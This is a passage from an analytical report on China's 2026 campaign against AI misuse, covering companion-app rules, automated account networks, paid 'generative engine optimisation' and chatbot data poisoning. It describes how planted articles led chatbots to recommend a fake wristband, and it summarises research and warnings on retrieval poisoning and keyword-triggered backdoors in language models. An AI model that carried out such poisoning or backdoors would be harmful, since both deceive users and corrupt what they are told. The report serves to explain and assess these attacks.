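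Under Article 8, these services may not spread obscene or pornographic content. Article 14 bars them from offering minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, and requires a parent's or guardian's consent before a child under 14 can use any other humanlike service. 解 and colleagues describe further duties:

- Providers must check users' ages when they register or switch on a companion feature.
- They must make clear that the user is talking to an AI.
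- They may not make replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or encouraging dependence a goal of the service.
- If a user appears to be in extreme distress, the service must respond with comfort and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly states an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- Providers must file a security assessment when they launch a companion service, and again if it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

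AlienChat had 116,000 registered users, well below the first of those thresholds. It would still have needed an assessment at launch if the rules had existed then.

According to Sixth Tone, the measures also require companies to send a reminder every two hours to users who seem overly dependent, so companies have to decide who is dependent. Hours of use are easy to count but may not show dependence, because a lonely night-shift worker and a teenager who has stopped seeing friends may spend the same amount of time in the app.

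The crisis duties respond partly to events abroad. *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛 et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on AI companions in the United States, discusses suicides among young users and the lawsuits that followed, including one against Character.AI. A suicide after months of chatting is a good reason to require a response when a user announces a plan to kill themselves, even though it does not show that the chatbot caused the death.

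### Adult users and the protection of minors

The measures ban virtual partners only for minors, but many adults lost theirs too. Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. On 15 July, Alibaba closed the one in Qwen and ByteDance closed the one in Doubao. ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to move their data to its character app Maoxiang.

The companies probably considered closure safer than sorting users by age. Children use Doubao and Qwen, which are general chatbots, for homework, so one mistake in an age check could give a 12-year-old access to a virtual boyfriend. A separate companion app can check every user's age before giving them access. Several other companion apps began asking for identity documents as users arrived from Doubao and Qwen.

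Li Linlin, 24, exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when it disappeared. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that other users uninstalled the apps in protest, tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere from old chats, or urged people to call the authorities. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, said AI had helped her when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her age there.

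Song also suspects, as many Chinese do, that the government wants women to have more children and dislikes anything that keeps them from doing so. The article provides no direct evidence for this, but the CAC's Spring Festival campaign against anti-marriage posts makes the suspicion understandable.

Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, argues that emotional investment in a chatbot can easily make people dependent and weaken their ability to handle conflict and form close relationships. This concern applies to adults as well as children, and it would justify reminders and clear warnings. But it is a poor reason to end someone's two-year relationship with a chatbot without notice, because doing so could cause the distress the rules are meant to prevent.

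Stricter age checks would not give adults more freedom to access sexual content, because obscenity is illegal whatever the user's age. With AI companions that don't produce sexual content, protecting children conflicts with adults' freedom mostly because it is hard to tell adults and children apart. A dedicated app with a reliable age check could keep children out and leave adults free to choose, but adults would then have to prove their identity to a company that also stores their most intimate conversations.

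## Automated accounts and data poisoning

A moderator can recognise an obscene reply or an AI clone of an actress from a single post. With automated manipulation, each post may look harmless, and the deception is about who controls the accounts or why someone wrote the page.

In September, the CAC cited three accounts as examples of water-army activity, one each on WeChat, Weibo and Douyin. Xinhua reported that they steered users towards AI "hosting" software, which runs a social media account for its owner. The CAC also mentioned imitating real people's comments and mass-producing near-identical text. It is unclear whether the accounts did this themselves or only advertised software that could.

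The term "water army" originally meant people paid to post comments. In February 2025, the CAC was already planning penalties for using AI to manipulate opinion in this way, according to China Daily (2025).

### How hosting software works

An ordinary scheduling tool publishes what a person has written. Hosting software also writes the posts and answers the readers. Li (2026), in *RedNote targets AI-run accounts with new governance rules*, describes accounts on Xiaohongshu (known abroad as RedNote) that used software to generate posts, comments, private messages and group chats. A network of such accounts typically works in five stages:

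1. The operator obtains accounts. Because Chinese platforms verify identities, many operators buy accounts registered in other people's names.
2. The software gives each account a name, a picture and some history, so that it doesn't look new.
3. It collects popular topics and has a language model rewrite other people's posts about them in many versions.
4. It publishes the results and replies to comments. Other accounts in the network may join in, which makes the topic look more popular than it is.
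5. The operator earns money from the platform's payments to creators, from selling goods, or from a client who wants to spread an opinion.

The April notice, as translated by GMT8 Press, covers bulk registration, account trading, software that controls many accounts at once, and fake traffic figures.

Shanghai police gave unusually detailed figures for one network. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that two suspects, Liang and Guo, ran more than 4,000 accounts from five computers and three virtual servers. Their rewriting tools could produce over 100 articles in five minutes. They published about 700,000 articles, which drew 80 million views and earned just over 80,000 yuan (about $11,000), an average of about 114 views and 0.11 yuan per article. Paying human authors even one yuan per article would have cost about 700,000 yuan, far more than the network earned.

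Because single posts reveal little, Xiaohongshu now looks for patterns across accounts. 中国宁波网's *小红书披露：超18万篇AI虚假笔记被处置 配合警方抓捕犯罪团伙6人* (2026) quotes Liu Xing, who heads the platform's work on AI content. The signs include posting at machine-like intervals, links between accounts, very similar content and deliberately not declaring AI use. One operator may run dozens of accounts, or more than a hundred, that send each other traffic and crowd out real creators.

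Innocent people can produce the same pattern. If 200 families agree to post the same complaint at noon about a developer that never finished their flats, their posts will also be similar, simultaneous and linked. Checking the registered names would not show which accounts are genuine, because bought accounts are also registered in real people's names.

Xiaohongshu may act against far more automated accounts outside the campaign than within it. In a notice carried by Beijing Daily in August, the platform reported action against just over 1,400 accounts in phase two, across all seven targets. As an example of water-army activity, it cited an account that taught people to register accounts in bulk and run them as a network. A few days later, *小红书封禁42万AI托管账号，AI赋能新电商为何先要“去伪存真”？* (爱喝汤的南方人, 2026) reported that the platform had acted against 420,000 AI-hosted accounts. That is about 300 times its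 phase-two figure and nearly nine times the CAC's total for all platforms.

The 420,000 figure comes from a self-published article and needs confirmation. It is also hard to reconcile with Xiaohongshu's statement that it dealt with 11,000 posts in 2026 for using AI to inflate traffic. The platform may have stopped most hosted accounts before they posted much, or counted them in another category.

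### The attack articles on carmakers

From July 2025, Li Auto, Xiaomi and Huawei's car business complained to police in Yantai, Shandong province, about a large number of articles on one platform that attacked the quality of their electric cars and the people who ran the companies. The case became widely known in April 2026 through a Xinhua investigation, which 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang, reprinted. But police had already announced arrests in the case on 17 December 2025, according to Deep News' *Xiaomi, Huawei, and Li Auto Report Cases* (2025), so the arrests did not result from the CAC's 2026 campaign.

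The groups behind the articles took comments by real internet users and had AI tools turn each one into several articles with different angles and wording. One Li Auto owner had joked that he had a strange illness that made him charge his hybrid every day to save petrol. The rewritten version kept the illness but added a complaint that the new model had massage seats and a fridge but still used the old battery.

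Members of one group used more than 30 agency accounts to control over 8,000 personal ones. These agencies, called multi-channel networks, manage online creators, and platforms let them run many accounts together. An agency account generally cost 10,000 yuan or more, and a personal account cost a few dozen yuan. Some of the registered owners did not know the accounts had been sold. One had handed over a phone at a market after hearing that people could get a free steel basin.

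The whole network would have cost a little over 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) at 30 yuan per personal account. One group earned 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a month, enough to cover that cost within three months.

One of the companies had suspected a rival or a blackmailer, but the police found that the money came from the platform, which paid according to how many people read and reacted to the articles. A couple surnamed Gao, who led one of the groups, had received more than 50 payments totalling about 1.8 million yuan. Controversy about a famous brand attracted readers, so the couple did not need a client with a grudge against Li Auto.

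The harm from the articles is hard to measure. Li Auto's orders reportedly fell by more than 5,000 in August 2025, and its market value by about 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). The articles may have contributed, but orders also depend on prices, new models and competitors, and neither Xinhua nor the police tried to separate these causes.

The police closed the 8,000 accounts and said in December that they had arrested 12 people. In April, Xinhua reported nine suspects without explaining the difference. The police also said the network's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, were scattered, while Xinhua said they were concentrated. Concentrated addresses would have made the network easier to detect, because a platform can easily spot thousands of accounts on one connection.

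The nine are suspected of infringing citizens' personal information, which concerns the bought accounts, not the content of the articles. Company lawyers told Xinhua that other charges are difficult because victims of insult and defamation normally have to bring the case themselves, damage to a company's reputation requires proof of a definite loss, and illegal business operation requires proof that somebody financed the posts. Li Xiaobo, a specialist at the People's Public Security University, wants lawmakers to improve the rules.

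An advantage of the narrower charge is that a court can establish that 8,000 accounts belonged to strangers without deciding whether a battery is outdated. A new offence of posting negative articles about companies could also be used against an angry customer. Platforms already have a reason to remove customers' complaints because of the CAC's campaign against malicious hype about businesses.

Payments are probably a better place to intervene. Liu Junhai, a law professor at Renmin University, told Xinhua that platforms should stop rewarding traffic alone and check more carefully whether accounts are genuine. If a platform had held back each new account's earnings until it confirmed who was using the account, the operators would have paid for 8,000 accounts and earned nothing from them.

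### How planted pages reach a chatbot

Attack articles need human readers, but a page aimed at a chatbot can work even if nobody opens it.

A chatbot that searches the web turns the user's question into search terms, fetches several pages and picks out relevant passages. The language model then writes an answer from the question and these passages. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model discuss events that happened after its training. But the model can't inspect a product itself, so it has to judge a passage by its wording, its source and its agreement with other passages.

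Planting false text in training data works more slowly. Training adjusts a model's billions of numerical weights to fit the text, so the text can keep influencing answers after its page has disappeared. An attacker can also alter a finished model directly. In April 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned of models that behave normally until a user mentions a certain keyword or type of product, CCTV News reported.

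| | What the attacker changes | When answers change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted web pages | Pages the chatbot may find | Within hours | Block or ignore the pages |
| Planted training data | Text used to train the model | When the next version comes out | Clean the data and retrain, or filter answers |
| Altered model | The weights, plug-ins or connections | As soon as someone uses that copy | Replace it with a clean copy |

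The April notice puts planted web pages and tampered training data under the same heading, although a chatbot trained on clean data can still repeat false claims from a web page it looks up.

### What generative engine optimisation sells

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means trying to get chatbots to mention or recommend something. It grew out of search engine optimisation, the practice of trying to move a website higher in search results. A company might do GEO honestly by publishing a clear page with a product's size, price and battery life.

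Some Chinese GEO companies charge 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months, according to China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies Chinese media. Datayuan's *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* (2026), a commentary in a technology newsletter, lists offers at 6,000 and 7,800 yuan a year, many with a guaranteed ranking.

Customers mostly pay for a steady supply of articles. One seller, surnamed Wang, told the state broadcaster CCTV that chatbots' algorithms change every week, so he has to keep feeding them new material. His company had served more than 200 clients in a year and promised each a place in the top three on any platform. It can't keep that promise if more than three clients compete directly, such as dentists in the same city.

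The trade also supports websites that publish the articles. According to the CCTV report in 环球网's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, some sites run hundreds of articles a day at a few dozen yuan each. A seller surnamed Li said that businesses hoped others would not poison AI while they did it themselves. Some paid for false material about competitors.

### The wristband test

CCTV broadcast these interviews and a test on 15 March 2026, in its annual consumer rights programme. For the test, an industry insider bought software called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System and made up a wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The software wrote more than ten articles, including fake customer feedback, and posted two of them through accounts the insider had prepared.

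Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. The chatbot repeated the invented features and recommended the wristband for older people and health enthusiasts, using one of that morning's articles as its source.

The insider then published 11 articles over three days: eight "expert" reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. This time, when asked simply which health wristband to buy, two chatbots recommended the Apollo-9 and ranked it near the top.

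The second result is more worrying because the general question put the Apollo-9 in competition with real wristbands and thousands of real reviews. A chatbot asked about the Apollo-9 by name could find only planted pages, since nobody else had written about a nonexistent product. But CCTV did not name the chatbots, say how many others failed to recommend the wristband, or report how often the insider repeated each question. The test therefore shows that 11 articles can be enough to get a fake product recommended, but not how often this works.

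Some later reports were imprecise. Cheng (2026) reports in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that two chatbots recommended the product within hours of more than a dozen articles appearing. China Media Project describes such manipulation as embedding hidden instructions, which is a different attack. The articles in CCTV's test contained false facts and did not need hidden instructions to influence the chatbot.

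ByteDance said that such systems did not affect its chatbot Doubao. Alibaba said that they did not affect the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model. That may well be true, but a model that reasons well can still recommend a nonexistent wristband if it relies on a false article.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* that the market regulator promised investigations the next day. China had no specific rules on GEO at the time, according to Cheng, although Li Fumin, a researcher in Shandong, considered the practice false advertising and unfair competition. In April the regulator made manipulation of AI rankings a priority for the year, according to Datayuan.

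Some of the product listings the authorities removed in phase one may have been for GEO tools, but the CAC did not say how many. It also published no count of poisoned answers or penalised GEO companies.

### How strong the defences are

The April notice criticises chatbots that don't cross-check their sources, warn users about risks or link to the pages they used.

GEO sellers have adapted to cross-checking. The insider in CCTV's test said planted articles should be numerous and take different angles, so that they seem to the chatbot to confirm one another. If an article costs 50 yuan to place, three apparently independent sources cost 150 yuan. Cross-checking is useful when the chatbot can tell whether sources are independent, for instance by noticing that every article about an unknown wristband appeared within the same three days.

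Links to sources help only the users who check them. CCTV's reporters traced the first answer to a single new article, and anyone who did the same would have become suspicious. But many people use chatbots to avoid reading sources.

Academic tests also suggest that a few texts can be enough to change an AI system's answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, a paper presented at a leading security conference in 2025, Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a database of millions. The system using the database gave the answer they had chosen about 90 percent of the time. Several defences, such as rewording the question and removing duplicate texts, proved insufficient. The success rate on the open web is probably lower, because a GEO seller first has to get a page into the search results, whereas the researchers put their texts straight into the database.

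DeepSeek's anomaly detection, which the CAC praised in July, protects training data. Such software looks for unusual patterns, like a sudden mass of near-identical documents. It would not stop a chatbot from finding a false page in a live search unless the company also applied it to search results.

Even in training data, the pattern may be tiny. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, found that 250 documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and planting a believable preference for one brand may be harder. DeepSeek's software might catch 250 documents that share an odd phrase, but the Xinhua report on phase one contains no test results of the software.

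Song Xiangqing, vice-president of a Chinese trade association, suggested to Cheng a "white list" of trusted sources. This would stop the Apollo-9, but GEO companies could get around the list by finding a listed site that sells space. It would also make chatbots repeat official mistakes. After the Guangxi floods, for example, a chatbot that trusted only government announcements would have repeated the early death toll for weeks. China Media Project argues that the state itself manipulates Chinese chatbots by building political bias into the models.

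Officials could also interpret "poisoning" broadly. The Ministry of State Security warned that hostile foreign forces might use generative engine optimization (GEO) to spread political rumours and distort facts, but it gave no example of this happening. If officials treat an unwelcome foreign news report as poisoning, the rule restricts what chatbots may tell people about politics as well as products.

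### Marketing and manipulation

Businesses scheduled posts and optimized pages for search engines long before language models. Liu Xing says that Xiaohongshu does not restrict AI tools in themselves, but that labelling a post does not excuse an invented experience or a false identity. Pages aimed at chatbots can be judged the same way, by whether the reader knows who is speaking and whether what they say is true.

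| Practice | Is the speaker's identity hidden? | Is the claim false? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bakery schedules a week of posts about its cakes | No | No | Allowed |
| A shop's software answers private messages as if it were the owner | Yes | Not necessarily | Risky, safer with a notice |
| A manufacturer publishes accurate specifications for chatbots to find | No | No | Allowed |
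| A manufacturer pays invented "experts" to praise a good wristband | Yes | Partly | Disguised advertising |
| A manufacturer invents specifications on its own website | No | Yes | False advertising |

The CAC's April notice targets the mass production of "low-quality homogeneous content", a description broad enough to include a bakery chain whose 60 branches post the same menu every morning. The chain hides nothing, but its accounts are linked and publish almost identical posts on a regular schedule, so software that looks for those signs may flag them. A platform could avoid such mistakes by letting businesses register their accounts as a group.

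A paid review that quotes invented experts does harm even when the product, such as a wristband, is good. Competitors that didn't invent experts lose sales, and later buyers have less reason to trust reviews.

### Coordinated posting by the state

The April notice does not exempt or mention accounts run by the government or its supporters, although there is good evidence that officials have organised posting by such accounts.

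The best evidence about fabricated posts inside China is older than today's chatbots. In 2017 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts analysed leaked emails from a district propaganda office in Jiangxi province. They estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly written by public employees. The posts tended to praise the country or change the subject instead of arguing with critics.

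Newer evidence about audiences abroad comes from a document held by Vanderbilt University. In it, the Chinese company GoLaxy presents a system for "guiding" opinion and lists state security, military intelligence and Hong Kong affairs bodies as users of parts of it. The company says it identified more than 3,000 main participants in two political controversies from 9.66 million Twitter users and 180,000 users in Hong Kong. The document is a pitch to officials, so the company had a reason to exaggerate.

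The Taiwan FactCheck Center describes a network of fake accounts that attacked Hong Kong protesters in 2019 and later praised China and criticised the United States using AI-generated profile pictures. It operated on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, which the CAC does not supervise. The network's content favoured Beijing, but that alone does not show who ran it. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger.

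To apply the rules equally, the CAC, which has its own ties to the propaganda system, would have to act against accounts run by propaganda offices. The published cases show no sign that it has. The September examples involve people advertising hosting software, and the police cases in Yantai and Shanghai involve people seeking traffic payments.

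## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether such campaigns work

All six kinds of case went through the same system, but the harm varies greatly. An actress whose cloned face is used to sell a cream has suffered a loss that a court can identify, but it is hard to say who is harmed by a depiction of Guan Yu firing a machine gun.

| | Who suffers | Legal class of the content | Would a label solve it? | Who faces punishment | How far moderators judge values |
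|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered services and missing labels | Usually nobody directly | Often neither illegal nor harmful | Yes for labels, no for filing | Companies, account holders, sellers of removal tools | Hardly at all |
| False news | People who act on it, rescuers, companies it names | Illegal if it is a rumour that disturbs order | Partly | Account holders, and authors whom the police fine or detain | Little for disasters, more for "unverified" claims |
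| Impersonation | The person copied, and buyers | Illegal | No, because consent is still missing | Sellers and other account holders | Little, except for parody |
| Altered classics and digital swill | Sometimes copyright owners | Mostly harmful only | No, because it deceives few viewers | Account holders | Heavily |
| Violence, sex and harm to minors | People whom apps undress, children who see the material | Obscenity is illegal, gore and suggestion are harmful | No | Account holders, and developers, who can go to prison | Considerably |
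| Automated manipulation | Readers, buyers, competitors, owners of traded accounts | Depends on the claims and the accounts | Partly, since it does not excuse a false identity | Operators of account networks | Little |

### Victims and values

These targets can be sorted by whether two moderators with opposite tastes and politics would reach the same verdict. They should agree that an advertisement copies an actress's face without her consent, or that an operator bought accounts registered to strangers, but they could easily disagree about whether a comedy has harmful values.

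Most rows of the table contain both kinds of target. False news includes fake floods, which someone can check, and superstition, which is more a matter of values. The sexual cases include a woman whose colleague used an app to make a fake nude image of her, and an adult who privately asks a chatbot for an explicit story. The CAC does not break down its totals, so they do not show how many removals protected a particular person.

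Companies can be identifiable victims too. In August 2026 the police publicised 14 cases, including that of a man in Guangxi surnamed Yu, who had used AI to fake a crash involving a branded car and the head of a company. Xinhua reported that most people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges. A fake crash is a good reason to act because the company can show that it never happened, whereas a customer's complaint about the brakes may be true.

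False military information is a harder case. In June 2026, as part of the campaign, the CAC announced penalties for accounts that had used AI to make it. According to Jiang (2026), in *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*, the CAC said the accounts had misled the public and damaged the military's image. Damage to an institution's image is a separate complaint from factual falsehood, because a true report of a fatal training accident could do more damage than a fake one.

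### Why removals can rise

The number of removals depends on how much abuse people post, how much of it platforms find, and how much lawful content they delete by mistake or out of caution. Suppose, with invented figures, that users post 10,000 abusive clips a week and a platform finds 4,000 of them. The weekly total could double in several ways:

| What changes | Abusive clips posted | Abusive clips removed | Lawful clips removed | Total removed | Abusive clips left online |
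|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Users post twice as much abuse | 20,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Software finds twice as large a share | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Officials demand more, and the platform deletes doubtful clips | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |

A regulator could announce 8,000 removals after either change. Better software would cut the abuse viewers see to a third of its earlier level, while stricter orders would leave it unchanged and remove 4,000 lawful clips.

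Shanghai's platforms removed more than 1.74 million AI-generated posts and penalised over 4,200 accounts between late June and 28 July 2026, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). That is roughly three times the pace of the 2025 campaign. Between the two campaigns, AI video had become cheaper, detection had improved and officials had pressed companies harder, and all three changes probably affected Shanghai.

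Penalties are also hard to compare. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) described the 3,700 accounts in phase one of the 2025 campaign as "shut down", while The Next Web wrote "shut down or penalised". If the 2025 figure covers only closures, part of the sevenfold rise by 2026 came from counting milder penalties as well.

Outsiders could measure abuse directly if they collected posts before platforms deleted them. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) did something similar on Weibo, checking the comment sections of 165 prominent government and media accounts about every five minutes, because the remaining posts reflect deletion as well as what users wrote. A team could save new videos under fixed search terms in the same way before, during and after a campaign, and have people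 judge them by one standard. The share of fakes among new uploads would then show whether people were posting fewer of them.

### An earlier Qinglang campaign

No published study appears to have examined the effects of the 2026 campaign. The closest is *The Costs of Silence* (Chi and Ke, 2025), which examines how a 2023 campaign affected Eastmoney Guba, China's largest social media platform for investors. In that campaign, the CAC acted against bloggers who spread rumours and against false negative claims about companies.

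Chi and Ke collected posts from January 2022 to November 2023 and used a language model to score how positive or negative each one was. They compared influential posters with ordinary active users, before and after the campaign began in March 2023. Officials reported that by the end of July, more than 86,000 pieces of misinformation had been removed and over 8,000 accounts permanently deleted across all platforms. Chi and Ke found 4,649 deleted accounts on Guba alone.

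Influential posters with a more negative tone became more likely to lose their accounts. Those who kept their accounts became quieter, publishing about 1 percent fewer negative posts and 7 percent fewer positive ones compared with ordinary users. The campaign targeted negative claims, so the larger fall in positive posts suggests that people had become cautious about posting anything.

The survivors' tone also became more positive, though the method may exaggerate this. Chi and Ke gave users a neutral score for any month they did not post, so a pessimistic user who stopped posting would appear more positive.

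Chi and Ke then used share prices to test whether investors were better informed. A price that already reflects what is happening at a company should move little when the company reports its earnings. After the campaign, the prices of the companies it was most likely to have affected moved more when earnings were reported, and they predicted future earnings less accurately. The stronger reactions occurred only at companies with disappointing earnings. Bad news was apparently reaching the market later than before, as one would expect if the campaign had silenced accurate warnings along with false ones.

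The study has weaknesses. The CAC does not publish its list of targets, so Chi and Ke had to estimate which companies the campaign affected. China had also just ended its pandemic lockdowns, and the recovery may have changed how investors reacted to earnings. Chi and Ke ran several checks for such problems but acknowledge they could not rule out every other cause. Their data also come only from Guba, so they omit anything banned pessimists wrote after moving to private chat groups.

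In September 2025 the CAC published cases from another campaign on the online business environment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China released second batch of typical cases* (2025), and the Central Cyberspace Administration ordered a further one in 2026. Either the conduct returned or it never stopped, although it might have been worse without the campaigns.

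### A clearer rule on Douyin

A campaign against online piracy had a more encouraging result. In *Copyright and Originality*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that short videos in a sample from Douyin became significantly more original after the government strengthened copyright enforcement. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group it affects less or not at all. Influencers responded more than amateurs did, and the campaign worked partly by making the platform's own controls stricter.

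The results on Douyin and Guba may differ because people barred from copying a clip can film a new one, while people barred from spreading misinformation about a company often cannot tell which doubts are safe to express. For the second group, the easiest way to obey is to say nothing. If this is right, a campaign against unlicensed footage of the 1994 *Three Kingdoms* should lead to more original work, while one against "distorted culture" should mostly lead to less work about the classics.

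### Campaigns against intrusive apps

China has also run campaigns against mobile apps that collect too much personal data, beginning in October 2019. By June 2022 the industry ministry had reviewed over 3.22 million apps, and stores had removed at least 3,000 of them, or about one in 1,000. Unlike the ministry, the CAC does not publish how much AI content it has checked.

Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance*, interviewed 18 engineers and other technical staff who had taken part in the campaigns. Six of them felt that intrusive apps had become less common. One of the six had once helped build a flashlight app that read users' calendars and signed them up for charges. Other research supports their impression, finding that fewer apps collect phones' identity numbers. The campaigns also led some companies to check privacy while they design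 an app instead of waiting for a complaint.

Six interviewees worried about evasion. One said that most companies keep certain settings on their own servers, switch off the intrusive functions while a store reviews the app, and switch them on again after approval. Others pointed out that people can install Android apps from a link, without using a store. An AI companion app could use both methods. It could, for example, loosen its sexual content filter once Huawei had approved it.

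The reviews were also inconsistent. Different stores sent developers different reports on the same app and treated popular apps more strictly. Companies usually had five working days to fix a problem, and some cut the pay or bonuses of the engineers involved. Even so, the campaigns were fast compared with the US Federal Trade Commission, which takes an average of 294 days to finish an investigation under the US children's online privacy law.

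Jing and colleagues found their interviewees mainly through WeChat groups about privacy compliance, so their sample probably leaves out people who ignored the rules. Eighteen interviews can show how companies comply and cheat, but not how often they do either.

### Pollution and straw burning

Most research on campaign-style enforcement in China concerns the environment. Feng (2019) describes the common criticism that campaigns treat every place alike, use extreme measures and often bring only temporary results. For example, a factory can slow production while inspectors are in town and speed up when they leave.

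Later studies are more favourable. Wang, Wang and Yin (2022), in *Can campaign-style enforcement work*, combined statistics with interviews and found that campaigns in several provinces reduced straw burning. Dong, Ran and colleagues (2024) studied cases from 2014 to 2016 in which environmental officials summoned other officials for a formal talk. They argue that the effects last longer when the central government has authority in practice as well as on paper.

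Repeating a campaign may matter as much as the authority behind it. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2025) uses confidential government data on individual firms to study environmental inspections that Beijing repeated in waves. Before the inspections, economically powerful firms broke more standards and received fewer penalties than other firms. The gap then narrowed significantly and stayed narrower between waves, presumably because local officials expected the inspectors to come back.

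The yearly Qinglang series resembles those inspections more than a single crackdown. But pollution research has two advantages over research on AI content. Instruments can measure smoke even if no official reports it, whereas only the platforms know how many fakes users uploaded. And the merchants who made AI clones of Wen Zhengrong could close and reopen under another name within a day, which a power station cannot do.

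The findings therefore apply best to companies. ByteDance has a licence and a known address, and it will face the same regulator next year, so it has good reason to keep its labels working after a campaign ends. Someone with a stock of cheap accounts has little reason to change unless the platform also stops paying them.

### When posts disappear but habits stay

Removing a post can protect viewers even if its author's behaviour doesn't change. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two American trials, with 200,000 users in total, in which the neighbourhood network Nextdoor filtered offensive content for randomly chosen users. One trial modestly reduced the amount they saw, and the other cut it to almost nothing. Neither trial led people to write less of it or to use the site differently.

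The filters on Nextdoor were not visible to users. Chinese platforms also often limit a post's reach quietly, and the trials suggest that users learn little from this. Account closures and public notices are more noticeable and may deter more people, but the trials did not test either.

The effect of banning a source can also fade quickly. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) measured how the European Union's ban on pro-Russia outlets affected Twitter users who had shared material from those outlets. Their posts became less pro-Russian at first, but by the sixth day the difference was no longer statistically significant. The proportion of their posts that counted as pro-Russian barely changed.

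Measures can miss their target and affect other users instead. When Weibo extended its display of users' locations, the change did not deter criticism from overseas but sharpened hostility between regions and discouraged some users from taking part, according to *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*.

### Why platforms remove too much

A platform can have a financial reason to delete a post even when it is 95 percent sure that the post breaks no rule. Suppose it expects to earn 1 yuan from the post. If the post does break a rule, there is a one in 10,000 chance that officials will notice and fine the platform 500,000 yuan. The expected fine is 2.5 yuan, which is more than the post would earn, so a platform that ignores the author's loss would delete it.

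Vague rules make this worse because the platform can rarely be 95 percent sure. In September 2025 the CAC launched a two-month Qinglang campaign against "negative emotions", including excessive pessimism and the spreading of anxiety. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) lists complaints about bosses and discussions of family trauma among the subjects flagged as negative. According to Wang's *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'* (2025), platforms responded by limiting or deleting posts without much distinction.

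On the first day of that campaign, platforms banned Zhang Xuefeng, an education adviser with 65 million followers. The authorities did not explain the ban, but he had often talked about how hard it is for graduates to find work. His accounts came back a month later. In his first livestream after that, he said that every university subject had great potential, which does not help students choose one.

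Hu Chenfeng, a commentator with more than 10 million followers, also lost his accounts without explanation. He had contrasted poorer, more nationalist users of Chinese phones with liberal city dwellers who use iPhones. Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, noted that Zhang had returned but Hu still had not. It argues that the CAC now removes signs of general disillusionment as well as political dissent.

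The CAC also directs the AI campaign, and the 2020 Provisions on illegal and harmful content are a legal basis for both campaigns. China Daily (2025) described these rules as the foundation for a wider drive in which regulators penalised Xiaohongshu over its trending lists and made Kuaishou promise tighter control of its own. Software that a platform builds to detect rewritten rumours would detect rewritten criticism equally well.

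Some of what the authorities suppress has nothing to do with mood. HRIC (2026), a monthly digest by the organisation Human Rights in China, reports that censors suppressed coverage of an April knife attack in Shenyang that killed several people. In May a coal mine explosion in Shanxi killed 82 miners, and online censorship followed the public anger. The digest also reports that police arrested 97 Tibetans under the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 for livestreaming and posting videos in Tibetan. Many other Tibetans stopped posting altogether. The CAC used the same law against ByteDance's unlabelled AI tools.

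None of this proves that the AI campaign removed political criticism. The published examples contain no such criticism, but they are a small, hand-picked sample. The Guba study comes closest to measuring the wider effect on speech, and in that study even people with good things to say about companies posted less.

### Political answers from chatbots

Controls on chatbots are harder to see than deleted posts. When a post is deleted, the user who wrote it knows that it existed, and a friend may have saved a copy. But someone who gets a bland answer about a mine explosion cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the information, withheld it or was trained only on the official version.

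Censorship can shape a language model's answers even without a filter, because the model learns from the text that exists. If censors delete critical accounts and state media publish thousands of approving ones, the approving ones influence the model more. HRIC cites a team from New York University, Princeton and the University of California, San Diego, which found that government control of the media already influences the output of the world's main language models. The effects were especially strong for Chinese users.

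The campaign added direct controls, including the stricter checks on source material that Xinhua reported. Such checks can keep a stolen medical record or an obscene story out of a model, but they can also exclude an independent account of a disaster. The CAC published no examples of what the companies had excluded.

### What victims and the public want

The CAC says it wants to curb misuse while fostering the "healthy and orderly development" of AI, according to Xinhua. Chinese AI companies may well benefit if fewer people associate their products with fraud. A regulator that makes platforms search for clones is far more useful to Wen Zhengrong than a right to sue each merchant.

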